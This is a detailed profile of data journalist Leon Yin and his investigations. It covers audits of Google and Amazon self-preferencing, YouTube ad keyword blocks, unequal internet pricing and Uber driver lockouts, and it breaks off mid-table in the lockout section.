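# Leon Yin: from computational social science to investigative data journalism at Bloomberg

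## Career, working method and present role

Leon Yin is an investigative data journalist at Bloomberg News. He reports on technology companies, mostly by collecting data they do not publish. He sends many chosen inputs to a search engine, a shopping site or an AI model, records what comes back and looks for patterns. Before Bloomberg he spent four years at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the technology industry, and before that he researched social media at New York University (NYU). He also writes *Inspect Element*, an online guide to such investigations, and teaches at the journalism school of the City University of New York (CUNY).

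### From ocean chemistry to Bloomberg

In an April 2023 interview with the journalism newsletter In Old News, Yin said that he had graduated from NYU in chemistry and had worked on computational oceanography. Talking Biz News gives the degree as computer science, but his own account fits better with his first job, an internship at NASA. There he merged results from many seawater chemistry studies into one database and wrote a model to process them in Fortran, an old language for scientific computing. The Markup's staff profile, *Leon Yin*, lists his NASA position as software engineer. He then worked at Sony as a junior data scientist before moving to NYU's Social Media and Political Participation lab (SMaPP), now the Center for Social Media and Politics. He was also a research affiliate at the Data & Society Research Institute.

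A talk by the reporter Julia Angwin about "Machine Bias", her investigation of software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, drew Yin to journalism. Angwin later founded The Markup and pitched it as a newsroom that would build its own datasets. Yin saw a chance to study platforms that his academic job did not cover, especially YouTube. While The Markup was interviewing him for a job, Aaron Sankin, one of its reporters, was also interviewing him as a source on memes and image campaigns.

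Yin joined The Markup in April 2019 as data science editor. He was uncomfortable with the title because he had never written a story, and he and Angwin agreed that he should report instead. When he left in July 2023, he posted a farewell note, *Remembering 4 years at The Markup* (2023), crediting his colleagues project by project. Adrianne Jeffries was his partner on the Google and Amazon search investigations, and Sankin was his partner on the ones about YouTube advertising and internet prices. Evelyn Larrubia worked on all four.

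On August 27, 2023, Yin posted on Bluesky about getting ready to go back to work after a summer off, which suggests he started at Bloomberg around September. He was still there in August 2026, when his CUNY faculty page listed him as an investigative data journalist at Bloomberg News and an adjunct lecturer at the school.

Two of the Markup projects won national prizes. In 2022 Yin and Jeffries received a Gerald Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism, in the personal finance and consumer reporting category for "Amazon's Advantage", their series on how Amazon ranks its own products. The Markup also named Larrubia, Gabriel Hongsdusit, Ben Tanen, Micha Gorelick, Ritu Ghiya and Jeff Crouse as members of the winning team. "Still Loading", the series on internet prices, won a Philip Meyer Award in the 2023 contest, and Yin shared the news in January 2024. Investigative Reporters and Editors,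 a journalists' association, gives that award for the use of social science methods in reporting. Yin's farewell note credits the series to Sankin, Larrubia, Jeremy Singer-Vine, Sisi Wei, Joel Eastwood, Hongsdusit and himself.

### Research at NYU

Yin described his NYU job to In Old News as "research scientist/engineer", while a 2018 press release on Newswise gives his title as "research scientist". His work clearly involved both research and engineering. According to a footnote in the lab report that lists him first, he wrote the code, ran the analysis and contributed to the first draft.

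That report, *Your Friendly Neighborhood Troll* (Yin, Roscher and colleagues, 2018), examines the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St. Petersburg that ran fake social media accounts around the 2016 US election. Twitter had released more than 9 million of the accounts' tweets. The team dropped tweets without links and accounts that posted in Russian, which left 556 accounts and about 209,000 links from January to November 2016. It compared these with 1,952 users who had tweeted about Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton at least twice, and with 1,344 accounts chosen with a random number generator. The team then sorted every link by the website it led to.

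| Share of all links leading to | IRA accounts | Politically engaged users | Random users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk news | 6% | 4% | 0.4% |
| National news | 11% | 13% | 1.4% |
| Local news | 30% | 1.9% | 0.33% |

The report's summary states that the trolls shared 50 percent more junk news than "typical" users, but that holds only for the comparison with politically engaged users. Compared with random accounts, they shared 15 times as much. More surprisingly, 27 accounts with names such as KansasDailyNews posted 80 percent of the IRA's links to local news, though the average link drew only 0.5 likes and 0.8 retweets. Twenty-seven is a minimum because Twitter had anonymized accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, so the team could label only the larger ones. Yin said in the press release that "we suspect" the trolls were exploiting Americans' trust in local media, which was suitably cautious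 because link counts cannot establish motive.

The study depended on *urlExpander*, a Python package Yin wrote to follow each shortened link to the page behind it. Most of the accounts used link shorteners such as bit.ly, so a simple count of websites would put bit.ly at the top without showing what people were sharing. The lab first released the package in August 2018, and Yin (2018) credits Megan Brown, Nicole Baram and Gregory Eady as contributors. In a demonstration with links from members of Congress, the NYU SMaPP Lab expanded 1,020 shortened links in about 21 seconds. Along with its report, the team published the package and the Local News Dataset, a directory of outlets with their locations, owners and web domains. A biography on LLRX, a legal research site, also names Yin as a contributor to a Python package for YouTube's Data API (application programming interface), which lets other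 programs request data from YouTube.

Yin told In Old News that NYU taught him how to design an experiment. In his later reporting, he still uses comparison groups and makes a habit of releasing his code. As in the troll study, much of the work goes into deciding how to classify each record.

### Audits and undocumented APIs

In an algorithm audit, the auditor tests an automated system from outside by giving it chosen inputs and measuring its outputs, without needing to see its code. In one of Yin's simplest audits, Jeffries opened a new Gmail account and subscribed to hundreds of political newsletters. The account had no reading history, so its owner's habits could not explain how Gmail sorted the mail. She and Yin then checked which newsletters reached the primary inbox and which went to the less visible promotions tab, and The Markup reported wide and seemingly arbitrary variation between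 them. An audit like this can show that a system treats similar inputs differently, but usually only the company knows why.

Audits often need a lot of data. Some companies offer official APIs with instructions, and researchers have used these to good effect. Yin gives the example of *Gender Shades* in *Finding Undocumented APIs* (2023), a chapter of his guide. *Gender Shades* tested commercial face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found the highest error rates on Black women's faces. But a company can close an official API whenever it likes. Yin cites Twitter, which began charging for access, and Facebook, which shut its API down.

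The alternative is to use undocumented APIs, the channels through which most websites fetch their own data. Outsiders can use them too, though the company publishes no instructions. The guide's worked example is Amazon's search bar, which suggests "spicy ramen" when a shopper types "spicy". The browser sends the typed letters to an Amazon server and receives a list of suggestions. Anyone can see this exchange in the network tab of the browser's built-in developer tools. The reader of the tutorial finds the request, checks that the response matches what is on the screen, copies the request and converts it into a few lines of Python. The reader then deletes the request's parameters one at a time until only the necessary ones remain. Once "spicy" is replaced with a variable, the same code can collect suggestions for any list of words, pausing for a second between requests.

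The response also contains fields that shoppers don't see, with labels such as "ghost" and "organic". These labels can suggest a story, but nobody outside Amazon has their definitions, so Yin tells readers to work out what they mean from many examples and from human sources.

Yin first used the technique when he and Sankin were testing which search words Google blocked for advertisers on YouTube, after their colleague Surya Mattu suggested watching the network traffic. In 2023 he told In Old News that almost every story he worked on depended on finding an undocumented API. These APIs have practical advantages over older ways of copying data from websites. A program that reads the visible page breaks when the layout changes, and one that operates a browser as a person would is slow. Yin (2023) concedes in *Journalists, You Should Be Looking for Undocumented APIs. Here's How to Start* that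 an undocumented API is even less guaranteed to last than an official one, and according to the guide, the odds of finding a useful one are low.

### How an investigation proceeds

The Markup worked from hypotheses. Angwin (2023) argued in The Markup that striving for "objectivity" can lead reporters into false equivalence, and that they do better to form a hypothesis and gather evidence to test it. In *Pitching Hypothesis-Driven Data Investigations*, Yin (2023) adapted Angwin and Larrubia's checklist for this approach into thirteen questions for *Inspect Element*, a guide he edits with Piotr Sapiezynski and Inioluwa Deborah Raji.

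The first question calls for a claim that data could prove or disprove. Jeffries started the Google investigation with "how much of Google is Google?", a good question but not yet a hypothesis, because someone still had to decide what to count. The next questions are who suffers harm and at what scale, who causes it, and which law, company policy or sworn statement could be used to hold them to account.

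Yin then runs a quick trial, the smallest analysis that would show whether a pattern exists, and takes the result to his editor. "Still Loading" began as an attempt to reproduce an academic study of internet providers. He tried one provider in one small city and noticed that customers with slow connections were paying the same price as customers with fast ones, so the team changed the story. A trial can also end a project if too many questions look unanswerable.

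If the story survives, the team builds a dataset for it and classifies its contents. *Pitching Hypothesis-Driven Data Investigations*, in a longer version with notes, describes the difficulty: "Seldom is the outcome you want to measure already encoded in a column." For example, no field in a page of search results marks an item as Google's own, so the reporters have to write a rule for identifying such items. The checklist includes naming the rule's limits and looking for outside classifications or experts to rely on.

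The written answers are expanded into a methodology, which goes to outside experts and to the company under investigation. The Markup then published it, sometimes at thirty pages, along with the data. Yin compares this with the older newsroom practice of posting a government records request and the documents obtained. He makes his request to a website instead, and posts what he asked, what he got and what he did with it. He told In Old News that the purpose is trust. Readers can see that the reporters were not p-hacking, which means running analyses until one happens to give a striking result. He likes to try a second classification scheme or model and disclose whether the answer changes.

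The second question on the list already assumes a victim, and the twelfth asks the reporter to draft the story's opening sentences before the data exist. A scientist would say this invites confirmation bias. The main protection is publishing the data and the alternative analyses. It is fairly strong, since a company with every reason to find a mistake reads the methodology before the public does, but it is weaker against choices made earlier, such as which company to test. Yin also claims more than the method supports when he says that anyone who puts the data together "will find the same conclusion". Others can rerun the code, but they might have drawn the categories differently, and results in his kind of work depend a good deal on the categories.

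His public statements about AI products are tied to specific tests. The guide notes that an academic study found racial bias in the ratings of Google's Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, and that researchers could check for it only because Google had opened the API to the public. When Bloomberg published its test of how OpenAI's GPT ranks resumes in March 2024, Yin wrote on Bluesky that the model's bias varied with the job and was not always against the same group. He has described his general aim as filling in evidence where there is only common knowledge.

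### Podcasters and detention transfers

At Bloomberg he has also applied the method to subjects other than algorithms. In January 2025 he and his colleagues published an analysis of nine popular YouTube streamers and podcasters with largely male American audiences. They reviewed more than 1,000 hours of video, covering two years of guests and transcripts. According to Yin's account on Bluesky, hosts and guests discussed voting and elections in 37 percent of the videos with over a million views. About half the time the broadcasters questioned the integrity of elections, and about half the time they urged the audience to vote or endorsed a candidate. Politicians and pundits made up an eighth of the roughly 900 guests but 30 percent of the thirty most watched. Because that 30 percent is only nine appearances, a few campaign interviews could account for the gap. The analysis also found that the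 shows booked more politicians and pundits before the election, a finding based on a larger group of guests.

For a May 2025 analysis of immigration detention, Yin, Elena Mejía, Rachel Adams-Heard and Polly Mosendz used more than thirteen years of records from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). They found that ICE was moving immigrants from the interior of the country to detention centers in the South and Southwest at unprecedented rates. Yin wrote that this reduces the immigrants' odds of winning their cases, because a detainee who is moved across state lines often needs a new lawyer. In Louisiana, the average distance to the nearest immigration lawyer was over 100 miles.

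The reporters also considered more innocent explanations. Border arrests had fallen to historic lows, which freed space in the largest ICE facilities, and interior arrests had risen. Yin granted that both explained part of the trend. But interior arrests were not at a record high, and the largest detention center in the Northeast had more than 400 empty beds.

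## Auditing Google and Amazon search results

Adrianne Jeffries's question about how much of Google is Google concerns self-preferencing, which is when a platform places its own products or pages ahead of competitors'. She and Yin measured it on Google in 2020 and on Amazon in 2021. Members of Congress referred to both audits within days, not always accurately, and the headline figure in each needs some explanation.

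### Google's share of the results page

Google does not publish a random sample of the searches people make, so Yin and Jeffries had to assemble their own sample. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Google's Search Results* (2020) describes their method. They used an undocumented API to collect suddenly popular topics from Google Trends, a public service, every six hours from November 5, 2019 to January 7, 2020. They then searched for each topic with a program that imitated an iPhone X in New York, without logging in to a Google account. After they removed duplicates and damaged records, 15,269 searches remained.

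Next they decided which parts of a page to count as Google's. They included anything that led to Google Maps, YouTube, Google Flights or a further Google search. They also included "direct answers", text that answers the query on the results page, such as a dictionary definition or a paragraph copied from another website. They reasoned that Google had selected the text and built the box around it. A link to an outside site counted as non-Google even inside such a box. Ads and AMP pages each had their own category. Publishers write AMP pages in a format Google created, and Google delivers them from its own servers.

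To measure area, they borrowed an idea from biology, where researchers stain parts of a cell to make them visible. The team wrote 68 small programs to recognize different elements in a page's code. They reopened each saved page in the simulated phone, recorded the position and size of every element, and gave it a color: yellow for Google's products, green for its answers, gray for non-Google results, blue for AMP and red for ads. Google's share was the yellow and green area divided by all the colored area, which left out white space and the search bar. The two reporters checked 741 stained pages by eye and found errors in 74, mostly text the programs had missed. Correcting the errors barely changed the full-page totals.

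| Share of area | First screen | Whole first page |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 62.6% | 41% |
| Non-Google | 19.2% | 44.8% |
| AMP | 12.1% | 13.3% |
| Ads | 6.1% | 1% |

The first screen is the top 15 percent of the page, about what an iPhone X shows before the user scrolls. In *Unlocking the Secrets of Algorithms*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's reprint of his In Old News interview, Yin recalled Google's share of the whole page as roughly 42 percent. The published figure is 41 percent, slightly less than outside websites received. Google's placement of its own material is more striking. The Markup's *Google Search Results Prioritize Google Products Over Competitors* (2020) gives the example of "myocardial infarction", the medical term for heart attack. Google's definition, question box, encyclopedia panel and row of related conditions came first, and a user had to scroll 42 percent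 of the way down the page to reach an ordinary result.

How much of this depends on counting answers as Google's own varies by topic. Yin and Jeffries published a breakdown for smaller samples of 700 pages per topic, and the results for two of the topics are quite different.

| First screen | Google products | Google answers | Google in total | Non-Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business searches | 27.8% | 19.5% | 47.3% | 32.6% |
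| Entertainment searches | 42.7% | 26.7% | 69.4% | 16.7% |

If answers count as Google's, Google has the most space on both business and entertainment searches. If they don't, it has less space than outside websites on business searches but still two and a half times as much on entertainment searches. The reporters also tried several other definitions on the full sample, and Google's share of the first screen ranged from 48.6 to 83.1 percent. Google came out ahead under all of them, though none excluded all the answers from its share.

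Google's spokesperson, Lara Levin, called the methodology "flawed and misleading". She objected that trending searches lean toward news and subjects with an encyclopedia panel. The reporters accepted that their sample might differ from a random one in ways they could not know. Levin also wanted AMP pages counted as outside websites. That change would give non-Google results 58.1 percent of the whole page but only 31.3 percent of the first screen, half of Google's share.

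Her better argument was that answers and suggested searches help users. The audit cannot settle that, because it measured space on the page rather than whether people found what they wanted. The evidence of harm came mostly from competitors. Chris Cummings, whose company owns the translation site SpanishDict, said the site got 80 percent of clicks when it was the top result and 2 percent when Google Translate appeared above it. He has an obvious interest in the matter, but the drop is very large, and Levin did not respond to questions about it.

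The Markup published the investigation on July 28, 2020. The next day, the House antitrust subcommittee questioned Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Markup (2020) reported that David Cicilline, the subcommittee's chair, cited the investigation as finding that 63 percent of Google searches end on a site Google owns. This was wrong, because the 63 percent was Google's share of the first screen, and the audit had no data on where people clicked. Pichai replied that Google shows no ads on the vast majority of queries, which did not address the point.

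In June 2021 Cicilline and other members proposed a bill, which never became law, to ban self-preferencing by the largest platforms. The Markup's *Lawmakers Propose Federal Legislation to Stop Google Preferencing Itself in Search Results* (2021) gave its investigation too much credit by presenting the bill as a response to an issue the investigation had "brought to light". The European Commission had already fined Google €2.42 billion over the same practice in 2017, and the House committee had opened its own inquiry into digital markets in 2019.

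### Blocked keywords on YouTube

Between the two search audits, Yin and Aaron Sankin tested Google Ads, the portal where advertisers search for YouTube videos to run ads on. For The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021), they collected racial and social justice terms from four advocacy groups, cut the list to 62 and ran each term through an undocumented API. Blocked terms and gibberish produced different responses, so the reporters could tell a block from a lack of videos. In November 2020 Google fully or partly blocked 32 percent of the list, including "Black Lives Matter" and "Black power", but offered advertisers videos for "White lives matter" and "White power". After the reporters contacted Google, it blocked those two hate terms and others they had pointed out. It also blocked more of the social justice list, bringing the share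 to 83.9 percent. The new blocks produce the same response as gibberish, so outsiders can no longer run the same test. Google's spokesperson, Christopher Lawton, did not dispute the findings and would not explain the blocks. He later told The Markup (2021) that videos on these topics "can and do monetize on YouTube". That is compatible with the findings, because the block stopped advertisers from searching for the videos but did not stop the videos from carrying ads. The civil rights group Color of Change cited the findings in a petition for a racial equity audit of Google, according to The Markup's *Citing Markup Investigation, Civil Rights Group Demands Racial Equity Audit at Google* (2021).

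### Amazon's own brands

In the Amazon audit, the reporters tested a claim the company had made under oath. In July 2019 Nate Sutton, an Amazon lawyer, told the House antitrust subcommittee that the company's algorithms predict what customers want to buy "regardless of the seller". That October Amazon added in writing that it did not consider whether a product was one of its private labels when ranking shopping results.

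Yin and Jeffries gathered 11,342 popular product searches from search-bar suggestions and lists Amazon gives its sellers. They ran them all on January 21, 2021, on a simulated desktop browser in Washington, D.C., without logging in. They analyzed only the 3,492 searches that returned an Amazon product on the first page, so the figures describe only searches in which Amazon competes.

Identifying Amazon's products took more work. The company uses "our brands" to mean both brands it owns, such as Amazon Basics and the less obvious Happy Belly, and other companies' brands that sell only on Amazon. It publishes no complete list, so the reporters compiled their own from the site's "our brands" filter, an undocumented API that returned "our brands" products for any search, and a bestseller list of Amazon devices, which the filter left out. The resulting public dataset of 137,428 products is useful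 but incomplete, since Amazon had told Congress in 2019 that it sold about 158,000 products under its own brands. Any Amazon product the reporters missed was counted as a competitor's, which probably made Amazon's advantage look smaller.

The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* gives the results for the first position on the page:

| | Share of listings | Share of first positions |
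|---|---|---|
| Amazon brands and exclusives | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Competing brands | 76.9% | 20.8% |
| Sponsored listings | 17.3% | 59.7% |

Quality did not obviously explain the gap. The reporters used star ratings as a rough measure of quality and the number of reviews as a rough measure of sales. In 65.3 percent of the cases where Amazon put its own product first, that product had a lower rating than competing brands further down the page. In 51.7 percent it had fewer reviews, and in 28 percent both were true. In one search, Happy Belly Cinnamon Crunch, with four stars and 1,010 reviews, ranked above Cap'n Crunch, with five stars and 14,069 reviews.

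### What the predictive model established

The reporters then asked which characteristics best predicted the top product. They used a random forest, a machine learning method that builds many small decision trees, each on a random part of the data, and takes their majority prediction. For each of 1,415 pairs, made up of the first and second unsponsored products on the same page, the model predicted which one Amazon had put first. Its inputs were differences in ratings and reviews, and whether each product was among the most clicked, sold by Amazon, shipped by Amazon, or an Amazon brand or exclusive. The reporters also included a random number as a control.

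With all the characteristics available, the model was right 73.2 percent of the time. Removing brand status lowered its accuracy to 63.5 percent, a much bigger drop than removing any other characteristic caused. With brand status alone, the model was right 70.7 percent of the time, which is the source of the "seven out of every 10 cases" in The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own “Brands” First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021).

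The model chose between two products, not from a full page of them as that wording could suggest. Random guessing would have been right half the time, and the random number alone scored 49.3 percent. The 70 percent figure may also understate how consistently Amazon's products rank above competitors', because brand status doesn't help when both products are Amazon's or neither is. In a made-up example, 45 of 100 pairs match an Amazon product against a competitor's, and Amazon's comes first in 43 of them. The model would get those 43 right and about half of the other 55, or roughly 70 in all.

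Even if brand status predicted rankings perfectly, that would not show that Amazon's ranking code uses it, because brand status may correlate with something the code does use. Yin and Jeffries had no data on return rates and no full record of sales or clicks, and they left out price because package sizes vary. If Amazon's tissues are cheaper and outsell the rest, a formula based only on sales would rank them first, and brand status would still predict the result.

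Amazon may also place its products through a process separate from search ranking. Of its own products in the first position, 83.9 percent (87 percent in the main story) were labeled "featured from our brands". Amazon's spokesperson, Nell Rona, said these were "merchandising placements", not search results or ads. "We do not favor our store brand products through search," she wrote. The company did not dispute the data or the analysis, but it declined to answer dozens of specific questions.

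The published numbers partly support her account of the mechanism. Of every 100 searches, about 60 had an ad on top, 16 a labeled Amazon placement, 3 another Amazon product and 21 a competing brand. Without the ads and labeled placements, Amazon had 3 of the remaining 24 top positions, or 13 percent, while its products made up 7 percent of all unsponsored listings. Amazon still had some advantage, but most of it came from the labeled slot. ProPublica's *Amazon's New Competitive Advantage* had already found in 2020 that Amazon was putting its own products in the top-left position on dozens of searches, and that brands could not bid for that position. Amazon could rank products neutrally and then put a promotion in the first position, in which case its statements about the algorithm might be literally true.

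The placements appeared inside the grid that Amazon labeled as search results in its source code. The code also marked them as sponsored, but shoppers did not see that label. Mary Engle, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the reporters that such placement is advertising "whether or not money changes hands". In a YouGov survey commissioned by The Markup, only 17 percent of 1,000 adults expected the first unsponsored result to be one of Amazon's brands.

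The audit is good evidence that Amazon put its own products first far more often than expected for the number of them, but much weaker evidence of how it did so. Julia Angwin went further, writing in The Markup that the deck was stacked against sellers "no matter what they did". The model cannot support that claim, because it did not test what sellers could change about their prices, and because competing brands appeared first slightly more often than Amazon's.

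### What Congress asked Amazon

On October 18, 2021, four days after The Markup published the investigation, five members of the House Judiciary Committee from both parties wrote to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, to demand answers. They wrote that recent reporting showed at best that Amazon's representatives had misled the committee and at worst that they "may have lied to Congress" (House Judiciary Committee, 2021). Yin wrote in his farewell note that Congress cited the investigation "as evidence of perjury and demanded answers", but the letter mentions perjury only in a sentence about what federal law prohibits. The members also relied on other reports, including one that Reuters had published the day before The Markup's, based on internal documents about Amazon's business in India.

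The members made five requests, due on November 1. In the two that related directly to the audit, they asked for a sworn explanation of how Amazon favors its own products in search rankings, "including through sponsored results that are undisclosed", and for a response to The Markup's story, including why Amazon did not publicly label these listings as ads. The other three were for a sworn account of how Amazon uses individual sellers' data, records of an internal inquiry into that subject, and the documents Reuters had described.

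In an unsworn reply, Amazon's vice president for public policy, Brian Huseman, wrote that The Markup had confused routine product marketing with search results. A lawyer for the company later told committee staff that Amazon was "adamant" that its search algorithms did not factor in whether Amazon sold a product, but offered no documents to support this.

On March 9, 2022, the members asked the Justice Department to investigate Amazon and its executives for obstructing Congress, which is a different crime from perjury. In the referral (House Judiciary Committee, 2022), they accused Amazon of lying in sworn testimony about its use of sellers' data. They cited The Markup at length on search results, but wrote only that Amazon's statements about them "appear to have been misleading". Amazon told The Markup that there was "no factual basis" for the allegations. The Justice Department did not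 respond to The Markup's request for comment.

### Later tests and rulings

Academic work has since supported the Amazon finding with a different method. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), the economists Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay had a panel of shoppers install a browser extension that recorded the search results they saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar observable characteristics. Because it used real shoppers' searches, the study avoids a weakness of the audit, which relied on a logged-out simulated browser. Both are still limited because researchers outside Amazon cannot observe everything the company may use to rank products.

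Critics of self-preferencing have had limited success in US courts. In August 2023 Judge Amit Mehta dismissed a claim by a group of states that Google had illegally reduced the visibility of specialized search services, finding too little evidence of harm to competition in the markets at issue. A year later he ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist, but he based that ruling on its deals to be the default search engine. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging among other things that it biased search results toward its own products over ones it knew to be better. That case could give a court access to the internal records the audit lacked.

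European authorities have gone much further. In September 2024 the EU's highest court upheld the 2017 fine over Google's shopping service. Then, on July 23, 2026, the Commission found Google in breach of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favorably than similar ones from other companies. The decision, European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers Google's services for comparing products and for finding flights, trains and lodging. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, reported that the Commission fined Google €890 million for favoring these services and for restricting app developers in the Play Store. The decision overlaps somewhat with the 2020 audit, in which Google Flights appeared above airlines' own websites in searches for those airlines. But the Commission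 had been pursuing Google over its search rankings since long before The Markup existed, so the overlap doesn't suggest that the audit influenced the decision.

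## Internet prices and driver lockouts

Yin worked on investigations of internet prices at The Markup and driver lockouts at Bloomberg. Both involved terms that a company offers to one person at a time, which are harder to check than a Google or Amazon search that anyone can repeat. An internet provider shows a household only the plans for its own address, and when a ride-hailing app bars a driver from logging in, only the driver and the company know.

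### One price for many speeds

The Markup began publishing the series "Still Loading" in October 2022. It started as a replication of a study in which Princeton researchers had found that the national broadband map of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was inaccurate because providers reported their own coverage and often exaggerated it. Yin said in NPR's *Your internet is slow because of where you live* (2022) that his editor wanted to know whether they were still doing so. When Yin joined internet offers from a trial in one small city to census data, he found that lower-income people were getting more of the slow plans, at the same price as the fast ones. The series then shifted its focus to customers getting a bad deal, from an original idea that Yin called "more of a policy story" in the interview that GIJN reprinted.

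The team kept the Princeton method, which *Decoding the Divide* (Paul, Gunasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes. Internet providers' websites have a tool that shows the plans available at an address. The Princeton researchers wrote a program to query the undocumented APIs behind these tools. The program submits an address, receives an ID for it and uses the ID in the next request, so it can handle thousands of addresses in parallel. The Princeton team had checked only whether service was available, but The Markup also collected speeds and prices.

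Published figures for the size of the dataset differ. The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022) gives 1.1 million offers, while Julia Angwin wrote in The Markup that Yin and Aaron Sankin analyzed more than 800,000 plans from AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink. Yin told NPR that they looked at 38 cities, but Paul and colleagues reported 43. The larger figures probably cover everything the team collected, and the smaller ones what it used to compare neighborhoods.

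On NPR, Yin gave an example from New Orleans. AT&T offered a household in Central City, a lower-income and mostly non-white area, 5 megabits per second (Mbps) for $55 a month. It offered 300 Mbps for the same price nine minutes' walk away, in the mostly white and wealthier 11th Ward. The first household would pay $11 per megabit and the second about 18 cents. This sixtyfold difference overstates the difference in value, since a household gains much less from its 300th megabit than from its fifth. The more practical problem for the first household is that 5 Mbps was a fifth of the FCC's minimum speed for broadband at the time.

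The Markup compared neighborhoods within each city by income, by race and ethnicity, and by whether they had been redlined, or marked as poor risks for mortgages on federal maps from the 1930s.

| Neighborhoods with worse deals | Share of cities |
|---|---|
| Lower-income | 92% |
| Highest concentration of people of color | 66% |
| Historically redlined | 100% (of 22 cities with maps) |

These percentages count cities, so a city with a small gap counts as much as one with a large gap. In Los Angeles, AT&T was 21 percentage points more likely to offer slow service in the poorest areas than in the richest, according to The Markup's *Los Angeles Becomes First U.S. City to Outlaw Digital Discrimination* (2024). All the speeds are those that providers advertised. Angwin thought the real disparities were probably worse because connections often run slower than advertised, but that follows only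 if slow plans fall further short of their advertised speeds than fast ones do.

### Income, race and the providers' replies

The providers denied discriminating. A spokesperson for CenturyLink's parent company, Lumen, called the accusation of redlining "offensive". Verizon referred questions to USTelecom, an industry group, which said that old equipment can cost more to run, so slow connections may not be cheap to provide. Jim Greer, an AT&T spokesperson, objected that the analysis ignored the company's low-cost plans and a federal subsidy for internet bills. A subsidy lowers the price of a slow connection but does not make it faster. The reporters answered in Fortune's *Internet providers are giving poorer, less white U.S. neighborhoods worse connectivity* (2022) that only about a third of eligible households in 30 major cities had signed up for the subsidy, and most of those used it toward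 their cellphone bills. Greer would not say how many AT&T customers were on either program.

AT&T had also told the FCC that it builds fast networks according to "household density, not median incomes". The Markup controlled for density and still found that AT&T disproportionately offered slower speeds to lower-income areas in most cases. Yin said on NPR that the team had also accounted for the number of competitors and the share of residents who already subscribed, and that the disparities mostly persisted. If anything, controlling for subscribers favors the providers, because fewer people will subscribe where the service is bad.

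His list of controls did not include income, which matters most for the finding on race. Six months before the investigation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had argued in *Broadband Myths* (2022) that income and barriers to adoption explained the gaps better than racial discrimination did. Paul and colleagues later supported part of that argument. They collected plans at 837,000 addresses in thirty cities and found that fiber, which gives customers the most speed for their money, was more common in higher-income areas. When they considered race independently of income, it did not correlate with where the fiber was. Their team had given The Markup technical help, so they were unlikely to be hostile to its investigation. Their result is consistent with the finding on income, but it suggests that the real racial disparities in who gets what may come largely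 from differences in income.

Paul and colleagues also criticized The Markup for leaving out cable companies, which serve most of the US population. This is a serious gap because a household with a bad offer from AT&T may have had a good one from a cable company, and the data cannot show how often that happened. Cable companies also offered up to 30 percent more speed per dollar where they competed with fiber.

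By the time Paul's team collected its data, some providers had begun blocking the direct requests that the Princeton method relies on, so the team had to build a tool that operates a browser instead. Researchers still gather prices one address at a time. *Robust and Extensible Measurement of Broadband Plans with BQT+* (2026) compares the price of a typical plan in each neighborhood with 2 percent of a low-income household's income, as a test of whether such households can afford it.

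### Digital discrimination rules

In January 2024 the Los Angeles city council passed a motion against "digital discrimination". Residents can now complain to the city's civil rights department about unequal internet service or deals, and the department investigates. According to Yin's GIJN biography, the council cited "Still Loading". The Markup's own report supports a slightly weaker claim, that a coalition of 70 nonprofits cited the investigation in a letter to the council, along with a local foundation's study of the cable company Charter. The passages The Markup quoted from the motion mention only "multiple studies", though one passage, on providers charging poor areas the same price for worse service, is very close to The Markup's finding.

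Congress ordered the FCC in 2021 to prevent discrimination in broadband access, including by income, and the agency was already drafting its rule when The Markup published. The rule, adopted by a three-to-two vote in November 2023, covered policies that affected protected groups differently, even unintentionally, unless the provider could show genuine technical or economic obstacles. It also covered price, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Adopts Rules Implementing Infrastructure Act Provision On Digital Discrimination*. Data like The Markup's could have served as initial evidence for a case under such a rule.

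On May 6, 2026, a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's 2023 digital discrimination rule in full, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule* (2026). The judges held that Congress had authorized the FCC to forbid only intentional discrimination, and that the agency had wrongly extended the rule to companies other than broadband providers. The FCC still has to write a new rule. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, who voted against the old one, called the decision a "common-sense win" in the FCC's *Carr Applauds Decision Overturning Biden-Era 'Digital Equity Rules'* (2026). John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said in Broadband Breakfast's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Discrimination Rules* (2026) that the agency must start over "with a tool that catches almost nothing".

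The change matters a great deal for investigations like this one, because a reporter outside the company can measure who gets which offer, but proof of intent is usually in internal records. In Yin's paraphrase, AT&T had told the FCC that without intent there was no discrimination, and the court has now interpreted the law in much the same way.

### How lockouts lower driver pay

In May 2024, Uber began locking New York City drivers out of its app when demand was low, and Lyft later did the same. Bloomberg's *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024) broke the story on June 24. Nikoloz Tsulukidze, a full-time driver, said a ten-hour day used to bring in $300 to $350 but now brought in barely $170.

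Both companies blamed the city's minimum pay rule, the first in the country for ride-hailing drivers. Under the rule, the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) compensates drivers for waiting by raising the minimum for each trip to cover the average wait. It calculates a utilization rate, the share of logged-in time that drivers spend with passengers, and uses it to set pay for the following year. The lower the rate, the more the companies must pay per trip. The rate for 2024 was 58 percent.

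A simplified example with invented numbers shows what a lockout does. Suppose the city wants drivers to earn $27 for every hour they are logged in. Drivers are logged in for a total of 1,000 hours and carry passengers for 540 of them. The companies then lock them out for 100 of the idle hours, with no change in the number of trips.

| | No lockouts | With lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours logged in | 1,000 | 900 |
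| Hours with passengers | 540 | 540 |
| Utilization rate | 54% | 60% |
| Required pay per passenger hour | $50 | $45 |
| Total pay at that rate | $27,000 | $24,300 |

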